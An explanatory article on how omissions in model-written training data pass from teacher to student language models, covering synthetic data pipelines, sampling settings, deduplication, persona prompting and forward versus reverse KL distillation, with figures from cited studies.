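# Inherited blind spots: how gaps pass from one AI model to the next through training data

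## Training on model-written data and what counts as a blind spot

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns facts, turns of phrase and ways of going about a task. A few years ago, people had written nearly all of this text, but now other language models write a good part of it. If one model never mentions something, a model trained on its output may never learn it, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

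### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the model that the one before it left behind. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers collect web pages, books, code and scientific papers, split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

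$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens available to the model, and $\Theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions. Training changes $\Theta$ so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually came next.

Model-written text reaches this stage in two ways. Developers add some of it on purpose by having a model rewrite web pages as study guides or dialogues, or write exercises from scratch. The rest arrives by accident, because some of the web pages they collect are machine-written.

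A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. So developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of what they want, such as a question with a good answer or a task with a record of the steps that solved it. A stronger model often writes these examples. The model that supplies outputs or scores is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Some developers also train the student on model-written documents about the values and behavior they want it to have.

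In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers often use another model, called a critic or judge, to comment on the answer or rate it. The judge's scores determine which habits training reinforces, even if the model being trained is never given any text the judge wrote.

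These stages are no longer clearly separate. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a team at the Russian company Yandex added records of software agents at work to the pretraining data and found that the model then did better on agent tasks after fine-tuning. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, goes further and combines all the stages into one, using SYNTH, a corpus that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A gap in example answers used to matter late in training, but in a recipe like this it is present from the first step.

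### How much of the data models write

One reason for the shift is a shortage. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) expresses it as a ratio,

$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{org}}|}{D^*(C)}$$

the amount of web-sourced text available for pretraining divided by the amount that a training run with computing budget $C$ could best use. Early on, $\alpha$ was above one and computing power was the limit. For the next step in scale the paper puts it at around 10%. Developers can repeat the text they have, but the benefit shrinks after a few passes. The other reason is that the web contains little of certain things developers want, such as worked reasoning written out in full.

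The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually open account of the result. It documents six models and the data behind them. Four of the six share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. That figure is probably an undercount. The team's own synthetic categories (mathematics, code reasoning, instructions, and texts that show planning or argument) make up about 45% of the mix on which it based its recipe, which is enough to account for the 10 trillion. The figure therefore seems to leave out synthetic text in the part labelled "web". That part includes Nemotron-CC, a public collection in which about three quarters of the retained tokens are rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs made from web pages.

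Model-written text can also enter training data through the open web. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on samples of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many training sets. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure may not hold for undated pages.

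Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate a much larger share for the whole web, about 24% of pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' misses and false alarms. That correction and different rules about which pages to count are plausible causes of the gap with Pew's figure. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain it, since English pages in the larger sample contain more AI text than pages in other languages. The share also depends on which sites a developer crawls. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Neither study measures training data directly, because developers filter what they crawl.

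Synthetic data here means training data that a model wrote. Fresh data means data that comes from people or from the world and has not passed through the models in question. Much data is a mix of the two. For example, *K2-Horizon* includes 14.6 million documents in which human programmers wrote all the code and a model wrote only the reasoning that supposedly led to it. When studying gaps, it is useful to ask who chose the contents of such a document. The model chose which reasons to give for the changes the programmers had decided to make, so any reason it left out is missing even though the code is real.

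### Three kinds of absence

A blind spot is content, a behaviour or a consideration that a model lacks or almost never produces, even though the task or real-world conditions require it. A tax adviser's chatbot that lacks information about tuning a lute has a knowledge gap but not a blind spot, because tax advice doesn't require that information.

The simplest kind of blind spot is missing content. Suppose a model writes a million recipes and none of them mentions that undercooked red kidney beans can make people ill. A student model trained only on these recipes will not know it. Facts like this belong to the tail, the many items that each occur rarely in a body of data. *It's All Training* gives the example of a model that has read articles about elephants but does not thereby know about giraffes. The paper also reports a test using 600 Wikipedia articles from outside the SYNTH corpus.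 On subjects inside the corpus, the paper's largest model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable facts it stated were right. On outside subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of the checkable facts it stated were right.

The model's refusals result from a design choice meant to prevent a gap in behaviour. If every question in a dataset comes with a confident answer, a student model sees no examples of anyone saying "I don't know". The SYNTH team anticipated this and made 20% of its question-and-answer rows end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge. A web-trained model of similar active size declined on only 7% of the outside subjects. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the added rows, since the web-trained model had probably read about more of those subjects and got 81% of its facts right. The team does acknowledge, as a limitation, that anyone training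 only on synthetic text has to engineer behaviours such as refusal, which ordinary human text might have supplied without that effort.

A missing consideration is a subtler kind of blind spot. For example, someone asks a model for help with moving an elderly father into a care home. The model's answer weighs cost, distance and quality of care, and a second model reviews it and asks for more detail on cost. Neither mentions what the father wants. Every sentence in the exchange may be true, and the model may be able to discuss a parent's wishes when somebody brings them up, but it doesn't raise them itself. A student model that trains on thousands of such exchanges learns to treat answers without that consideration as complete.

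The training formula treats missing facts and missing behaviours differently. It sums only over tokens in the text, so a fact that never appears contributes no term, and training on that text does little to strengthen or weaken the student's knowledge of it. When a behaviour such as saying "I don't know" is missing, the text still contains the questions, each followed by a confident answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making the confident answer more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, including "I don't know". A student can therefore become less likely to show a behaviour it learned in pretraining, even if it never sees an example that argues against it.

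### Omissions, errors and biases

*K2-Horizon* tolerates many errors in its synthetic pretraining text and leaves most of that text unchecked, arguing that a document containing 2 + 2 = 5 has one wrong token and that the tokens around it still teach correct things. This is a fair argument for scattered errors, because correct examples elsewhere outweigh the wrong one. It does not apply to an omission that every document shares, because there are then no correct examples elsewhere.

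Data are biased when they contain too much of one thing and too little of another. An omission is the extreme case, where something's share falls to zero or close to it, so the two differ by degree. In practice, they also differ in how people find them. The K2 team found a bias when it had a model write programming tasks and 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. Anyone who reads a dozen of the tasks will notice the phrase, and the team removed it.

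The other incident concerned 2.3 million records of an agent solving coding tasks. The team had worked hard to vary the tasks, but in every record the code sat in a folder named /workspace, which does not look odd in any single record. When evaluations kept the code elsewhere, the model still looked for /workspace, needed twice as many commands if the task did not name the folder, and passed 40% fewer tasks. People had set up the folders, so this gap came from the teacher model's working environment rather than from the teacher itself.

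Reading samples of data, which the K2 team recommends as one of its most valuable practices, shows what is in them. To find what is not, one needs a list from outside. Coverage is the share of a stated reference set (words, facts, topics, skills, situations) that a dataset or model contains. If $R$ is the reference set and $D$ the set of things found in the data,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}$$

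and the number means nothing until someone has said what $R$ is. Test scores in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* make this concrete. On TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super base model scored 89.8% and Yandex's model 79.0%. On WikiWebFacts, which Yandex built from Russian encyclopedias and search queries, the order flips, with 72.8% for Nvidia's model and 86.5% for Yandex's. (The second test is in Russian, so it measures command of the language as well as knowledge.) A developer who had only the English test would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

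The same Yandex team faced the problem when grading questions that ask for a list. For some of these, it fixed a complete set of correct items and counted any missing item as a mistake. An omission becomes an error once someone has written down everything that should be there, but no such list exists for most of what people ask a language model.

### The chain from source text to the next model

The kidney-bean warning has to make it through several steps before a student model can learn it, and it must first be in the source text. The SYNTH team began with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers rank as vital. After intermediate tests exposed gaps, the team added 8,698 specialised articles in law, medicine and chemistry. It also added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking, because an encyclopedia has little on practical matters of that kind. Without those pages, the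 corpus might never have included a warning about beans.

Next, the teacher writes the recipes and may leave the warning out of most or all of them. A filter, meaning a rule or model that decides which synthetic examples to keep, may then discard the few recipes that still have it. The remaining recipes go into training, where a handful of mentions among billions of sentences may have no effect on the student. At the rating stage, a judge that does not check for the warning gives the same score with or without it, and a judge that gives short answers higher scores will lead the student to leave it out. Testing is the last chance to catch the loss, but only if the tests include a question about beans.

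Each of these steps also allows a repair. The K2 team made its repair in the training data. From the fourth stage of mid-training (a phase between pretraining and post-training), it used versions of its agent records with varied folder names and added a turn in which the agent checks where it is. Such repairs take little work once someone knows what is missing. A gap that nobody notices passes to later models, because student models' output ends up on the web and in new synthetic datasets that the next developers train on. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the risks of synthetic data, including the degradation over repeated rounds of training that researchers call model collapse, compound with every iteration unless developers anchor the process in real data and audit it.

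Different developers can also train on the same dataset. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, names Nemotron-CC v2.1 as a principal source of its refreshed English web and code data. *K2-Horizon* draws on the same collection. The two developers are in different countries, but a subject missing from that collection could be poorly covered in both models.

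## How gaps enter when a model writes a dataset

To make a synthetic dataset, developers usually list topics or collect seed documents, turn each one into prompts, have a model write text in response, and remove duplicates. They often then apply a quality filter. Material can drop out at every step, and later steps rarely bring it back. Even when every step works correctly, chance leaves out some rare topics.

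### The odds of missing a rare topic

Suppose 1 in every 100,000 documents that people write deals with poisoning from undercooked kidney beans, and a model writes documents with topics in the same proportions. The chance that any one document is about something else is $1-p$, where $p$ is 1/100,000. If the documents are independent of one another, the chance that all $n$ of them are about something else is

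$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a dataset of 100,000 documents, $np$ is 1, so the dataset has one document on the topic on average, but the probability that it has none is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

If the model writes about the topic half as often as people do, $np$ falls to 0.5 and the chance that the topic is absent rises to about 0.61. One missing topic may not matter much, but many topics are this rare. Out of 1,000 of them, about 370 would be missing if the model wrote about each at the human rate, and about 610 at half that rate. A larger dataset can lower the chance of absence to 5%, but this takes 300,000 documents at the human rate and 600,000 at half that rate.

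Real pipelines are more likely than this to miss a topic, because their documents are not independent. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 topics at random and has the model write 100 documents on each. The dataset still has 100,000 documents, but they come from only 1,000 draws, so the chance that kidney beans are absent is about 0.99.

### Topic lists and seed documents

The choice of seed articles limited what the SYNTH corpus could cover, even though people chose them with care. The team used every section of the top 10,000 articles on Wikipedia's list of vital articles, but only the opening summary of the next 40,000, so the pipeline had no source text for the rest of those pages. In *It's All Training*, the team calls its seed articles a "hard ceiling" on what the models can know. It also acknowledges that the seeds reflect what English-speaking Wikipedia contributors find relevant, although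 about a fifth of the corpus is in other languages.

Other pipelines have no seed documents, and the model writes the topic list itself. The chance that an item appears in a document is then

$$p = \sum_{t} P(t)\,P(\text{item} \mid t)$$

where the sum runs over the topics $t$ on the list, $P(t)$ is the share of documents on that topic, and the last term is the chance that a document on that topic mentions the item. If no listed topic leads the model to mention the item, every term is zero. Then $p$ is zero, $(1-p)^n$ is 1 for any $n$, and a billion more documents will not help. A model might list bread, pasta and knife skills and leave out food poisoning. The bean warning could still turn up in a recipe for chilli, so the limit is strictest for things that come up only when somebody asks about them.

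A longer list helps up to a point. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many correct answers. The first 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% of the correct ones, and 1,000 answers covered 96.5%. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 92.8% to 94.1%. Unlike a subject such as cooking, these questions have a complete set of correct answers.

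Lists written by people have the same limit. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), on synthetic conversations with experts, points out that a hand-written list of personas or scenarios only covers what its designer anticipated. The cases it misses tend to be the useful ones, such as a user who gradually discloses something serious, or who stays confused for many turns.

One way around this is to take the list from a source independent of the model. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, generated training data for coding agents by starting an agent at every function in a codebase. They told the agent that the function had a type of bug drawn at random from 51 types compiled from published studies of real software. Any bug type missing from those studies would also be missing from the list, but the researchers kept the instructions vague, and the agent often made other kinds of changes,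 such as tidying code.

### Personas and attribute lists

The second step turns topics into prompts. The SYNTH team found that one large model with a rotating set of instructions produced questions in a narrow range of phrasings and formats. The team switched to a smaller model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it to write questions under constraints drawn at random from six lists, including question type, difficulty and the kind of user asking.

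Attribute lists like these do make synthetic data more diverse. *Privasis* (2026) describes a pipeline that invents personal records, such as letters and medical notes. When its developers removed the controls for record type and format, the records became much less varied in meaning, even though another component meant to preserve diversity was still running. However, *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that data generated from attribute prompts in earlier work was still less diverse than real data.

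Personas are a popular kind of attribute. A developer tells the model to write as, for example, a retired nurse from Ohio, and expects many such personas to produce a spread of views. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o and questions from American opinion surveys. They gave each persona six demographic attributes and asked it the same question 50 times. For 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Real people who share six attributes still disagree. On questions like these, a developer who asks 100 personas 50 times each therefore gets something closer to 100 independent answers than to 5,000.

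The details within persona texts repeat too. *Synonymix* (2026) generated life stories for different personas and found that the facts varied, but several stories had the same fluorescent lamp and the same kitchen floor. *Persona Generators* (2026) used a model to evolve programs that spread personas across the whole range of possible traits and opinions, including combinations that are rare in the population. The resulting personas covered more of that range than the baselines did, but language models also helped write the questionnaires that define the range.

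### Sampling settings

When the model writes, the developer's sampling settings change its next-token probabilities before the program picks a token. Temperature, written $T$, is the most common setting:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Suppose the choice of topic is a single pick between many options, one with a probability of 1 in 100 and another with 1 in 100,000. The first is 1,000 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, about 19,000 times as likely at 0.7, and a million times as likely at 0.5. If the common topic still makes up 1 document in 100 at a temperature of 0.7, the rare one appears in about 1 in 1.9 million, and a dataset of 100,000 documents has about a 95% chance of not including it.

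Top-p sampling goes further by keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and setting the probability of every other token to zero. A token outside that set cannot appear at that point in the text, no matter how many times the developer samples. This does not necessarily remove a whole topic, because a different opening sentence may still lead to it.

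Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. In one test, they took an unfinished story, tried next tokens that the model ranked anywhere from first to 80,000th, let the model finish the story each time, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good continuations were scattered far down the ranking among bad ones, so any cutoff either loses good tokens or lets in bad ones. Small losses also compound over a text, so a rule that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 branching points keeps only 12% of the good texts.

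For comparison, the researchers built a filter that kept only tokens judged good, and applied it only to the first two tokens of a text. Its average diversity score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best cut-off rule and 0.25 for top-p. Scores varied a lot within each method, so the exact differences between methods are uncertain. No developer could use this filter at scale, because each token has to be tested in advance, but the result suggests that the models assign some probability to good alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom reaches.

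Most models that write datasets have had instruction training, which narrows their output before any setting applies. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at a temperature of 1, and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. They calculate that for some such tasks, only a temperature of about 17 would restore the right proportions, and the maximum available was 2. The mismatch between requested and actual proportions grew at each stage of post-training in OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released every intermediate version. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), it rose from 0.24 in the pretrained model to 0.44 in the final one.

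Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers during training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. Here "typical" means that a pretrained model gives the text a high probability. If a developer trains on such ratings, then among answers of equal quality the ideal result is

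$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, this has the same form as sampling at a temperature below 1. The derivation covers only training on ratings, and Jang and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a Mistral model that had no such stage, so there must be other causes as well.

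### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates mostly helps rare items, because it reduces whatever the model repeats, but it can also remove distinct questions that have similar wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, describe a pipeline from the Chinese company Tencent that writes questions about Wikipedia facts. It keeps at most two questions per fact and also compares questions by the three-character sequences they share. "Who won the prize in 1987?" and "Who won the prize in 1988?" share 22 of their 24 sequences but ask about different people. Whether both are kept depends on how strict the similarity threshold is. The facts most at risk are in long tables and lists, where only a name or a date changes from row to row.

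Duplicates are less of a problem when the prompts differ from the start. Shen and colleagues filtered out repeated code changes but rarely found any, presumably because each attempt began at a different function.

### Rewriting real documents

A developer can give the model a real document and ask for a new version, instead of asking for text on a topic, so that the variety comes from the source. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) tested this by having a model rewrite 100,000 toxic forum posts in clean language. The rewritten posts were about as diverse as the originals, while conversations that a model had written from prompts alone fell into a few dense clusters.

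Model-written text can lose facts from its source even when overall diversity is similar. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the facts in Wikipedia articles appeared in the text that models produced from them. A method called WRAP, which rewrites each passage in four styles, kept 73.0%. The five prompts behind Nemotron-CC, the collection that the K2 and SK Telecom teams drew on, kept 77.0%. In articles with 100 or more facts, these figures fell to 61.2% and 66.5%. Nobody seems to have measured this for the web pages in Nemotron-CC itself, where the share could be quite different.

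The researchers also read 200 of the missing facts. Many concerned people, organisations or places that an article mentions only in passing. Others were rows in a table. For example, the model wrote a question about an award but none about who won it in a given year. The model also dropped the day and month from dates. It probably left these details out because they are sensible things to omit from a summary.

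Their own method, AFCS, first has a model extract the facts one at a time and then asks for text that includes each one. This raised coverage to 85.1%. But a model also wrote the list of extracted facts. On 500 articles that the researchers checked by hand, the extraction step found 87.6% of all facts and 82.4% of those in tables and lists. The later steps have no instruction to mention the facts that extraction missed.

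### Asking for several answers at once

A model that picks 42 four times out of five can still describe an even spread of numbers when asked for one. Jang and colleagues found this in several tasks. When they asked GPT-4o to state the whole distribution in one reply, the mismatch with the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Zhang and colleagues based a prompt on the same observation. It asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time.

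Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found little difference between the two kinds of list.

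Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style maths questions with each prompting method, had a third model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested as a plain list raised it to 34.3% and those from the best version with probabilities raised it to 37.5%. The prompts may also have changed the difficulty or quality of the questions, so diversity may not account for the whole difference.

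The method aims to recover the distribution of the pretraining data, which limits how much rare material it can produce. A Claude model asked for US states with probabilities gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus. A topic that is rare on the web therefore stays rare, unless the developer uses the prompt to ask specifically for unlikely answers.

### How alike different models' answers are

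A developer could also use several teacher models, so that one might cover what another misses. If three models each have a 0.6 probability of missing a topic, and their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is about 0.22. If they all miss the same topics, the probability stays at 0.6.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and report 25 of the models in detail in *Artificial Hivemind*. They measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise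 an iPhone case. The researchers could not establish why, but mention shared training data and contamination with synthetic text as possible reasons.

These scores make the answers seem more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject, length and tone. Some convergence remained after allowing for this, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

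Counting ideas directly is more informative about gaps. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the original study's data. The newer models used 37 different comparisons, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. A pipeline that asks for one metaphor per call and keeps the first would have lost most of these comparisons.

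Neither study compares the models with people, who have themselves been comparing time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that models had written most of them. They also varied the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In a wider test on 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The new wording seems to have spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already used.

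### Factual recall after training on synthetic text

There is little evidence on whether a model trained on such data knows less, because few developers train models entirely on synthetic text. The SYNTH team asked its models and several others what they knew about 500 subjects from its seed articles, split the answers into individual facts, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of stated facts that the subject's Wikipedia article supported.

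| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (SYNTH) | 56 million | 180 billion | 16.3% |
| Baguettotron-350M (SYNTH) | 321 million | 200 billion | 32.4% |
| Baguettotron-600M (SYNTH) | 594 million | 158 billion | 41.7% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (SYNTH) | 13 billion, 1 billion active | 50 billion | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 600 million | about 36 trillion | 31.6% |
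| OLMoE (web text) | 7 billion, 1 billion active | about 5 trillion | 33.4% |

("Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for each token.) On these subjects, the SYNTH models beat models of similar size trained on far more text. But the subjects all come from SYNTH's own seeds, and outside them the web-trained OLMoE was more accurate. The SYNTH models also did much worse than Qwen3-0.6B on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the team attributes to SYNTH's limited seeds.

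Model size is the biggest confound. The four SYNTH models learned from the same corpus, yet the score nearly triples from the smallest to the largest. *It's All Training* cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the smallest SYNTH model a capacity of 14 to 25 megabytes. If that model fails to state a fact, the fact may have been in the data but the model had no room to store it. Low recall in a small model trained on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the text.

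Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of the same size. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, generated by a different method each time, and tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. The model scored 23.1% before this training, 26.4% with the Nemotron-CC prompts and 29.8% with AFCS, the best method. A 32-billion-parameter model with no extra training scored 29.2%, about the same as the smaller model with AFCS.

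AFCS had its largest advantage on obscure subjects. On subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, the smaller model scored 20.6% with AFCS and 14.7% with either rewriting method. On subjects with more than 10,000 views, the three methods scored within three points of each other. In another run, the researchers used only questions and answers, dropped half of the facts, and used the same training budget for more questions about the rest. The score fell from 27.0% to 24.8%, so the extra practice did not make up for the missing facts.

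## What a student model can and cannot learn from a teacher

A model trained on a synthetic dataset may not learn the bean warning even if the dataset includes it. Whether it does depends on how the developer trains it and on what it learned beforehand. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. Developers use it mainly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. One common form passes on the teacher's skills but few of its facts. Distillation can also pass on traits that the training text never mentions.

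### Forward and reverse KL

At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and so does the student. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and there are two ways to calculate it:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \parallel P_S) = \sum_y P_T(y) \ln \frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(P_S \parallel P_T) = \sum_y P_S(y) \ln \frac{P_S(y)}{P_T(y)}$$

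Here $P_T(y)$ is the teacher's probability for token $y$ and $P_S(y)$ is the student's. Forward KL weights each token by $P_T(y)$, so it is large when the student rarely produces tokens that the teacher produces. Reverse KL weights by $P_S(y)$ instead, so it is large when the student produces tokens that the teacher rarely does. Ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written text minimizes a form of forward KL, because each kind of answer appears in the data about as often as the teacher writes it.

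Suppose a teacher says "I don't know" to 1% of questions of a certain kind and answers the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat each response as a single choice between these two options.

| Teacher abstains | Student abstains | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 1% | never | infinite | 0.010 |
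| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| never | 1% | 0.010 | infinite |

If the student stops abstaining, forward KL becomes infinite but reverse KL reaches only 0.010. More generally, if a student drops behaviours that make up a share $\varepsilon$ of what the teacher does, and copies the rest in proportion, reverse KL is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. This is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so dropping a rare behaviour raises reverse KL very little.

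Forward KL and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so if the teacher abstains 1% of the time, a perfect student would too under either measure. In practice, training stops before that point, so the result also depends on how strongly each measure pulls the student towards the teacher. If the student abstains only 0.0001% of the time, the pull on its score for "I don't know" (the number that the model converts into a probability) is about 1,000 times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL, because reverse KL scales the pull by the probability that the student already gives the token.

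If the teacher almost never abstains, training the student to match it with forward or reverse KL cannot teach the student to abstain, and it reduces any tendency to abstain that the student already has. If the student abstains 1% of the time and the teacher 0.0001% of the time, reverse KL pushes the student to stop abstaining about nine times as strongly as forward KL does.

A rare behaviour, like a rare topic, can be missing from the data by chance. If a developer collects only 100 responses from a teacher that abstains 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of them is an abstention. In that case, the student trains as if the teacher never abstained.

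### Facts and skills in on-policy distillation

A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it token by token, usually with reverse KL. It is now common in post-training, including that of Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested what this method passes on. Real facts and real reasoning are hard to separate, so they made artificial versions of both. Their facts were 25 tables of random digits. Each table assigns a digit to every pair of digits, with no rule behind it, so a model can only get an entry right if it has learned that entry. The skill was combining lookups in the right order. With the symbol $\circ_k$ for a lookup in table $k$,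 the two structures look like this:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before, while in a tree the model has to finish one branch, then another, and then go back for the first result. The test problems had seven lookups each.

The students and teachers all began as copies of the same model, which had learned 20 of the tables and could solve chains but not trees. The fact teacher then learned the five remaining tables, the skill teacher learned to solve trees with the original 20 tables, and a third teacher learned both. This separated the two abilities well. In the version built on Qwen3-4B, the fact teacher scored 100% on the five new tables and 0.60% on unfamiliar trees, while the skill teacher scored 0% on the new tables and 100% on the trees.

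The researchers then ran reverse-KL on-policy distillation on four models from three families. Students of the skill teacher solved 79.10% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in training. A control group, whose teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, solved 0.72%. Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.12% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.54% of chains of these lookups. Giving each student 32 attempts per question raised the single-lookup figure only to 15.74%, so extra attempts recovered few of the missing answers.

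This method differs from ordinary fine-tuning in who writes the text and which KL the developer uses, so Tang and Yang varied the two separately in two of the models. When the student wrote the text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. When the teacher wrote the text, forward KL gave almost the same results (54.05% and 93.00%). The choice of KL therefore determined whether the student learned the facts, while having the student write the text mainly helped with trees.

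The weak pull in the abstention example explains most of this. A student that has never seen a table may be nearly certain of a wrong digit. Reverse KL penalises the wrong digit, but it raises the right digit's probability only in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, which is close to zero. Forward KL weights the right digit by the teacher's probability, which is close to one.

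Combining the two measures can work better than using either alone, depending on the method. ToDi, which sets the balance between them separately for each token, reached 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on unfamiliar trees in Qwen3-4B. Another method, which uses a symmetric mixture of the teacher's and student's probabilities, reached only 9.1% on the tables.

Tang and Yang also tried reverse-KL distillation on real questions. They collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after Qwen3-4B's training data ends, and fine-tuned a teacher on the answers until it scored 84.55%. Distillation on the same 809 questions did not help the student, which scored 11.25% before and 9.64% after. In competition mathematics, distillation from a teacher that scored 43.78% raised its student's score from 17.41% to 23.88%.

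Some on-policy training can teach a model new facts. Tang and Yang cite earlier work on a method called SDFT, in which a model gained facts from a copy of itself that had the new information in its prompt. But if a student lacks the bean warning, standard on-policy distillation from a better-informed teacher is unlikely to supply it. Progress on other tests may also hide the gap, because the student does get better at reasoning with the facts it has.

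### Actions the teacher never needs

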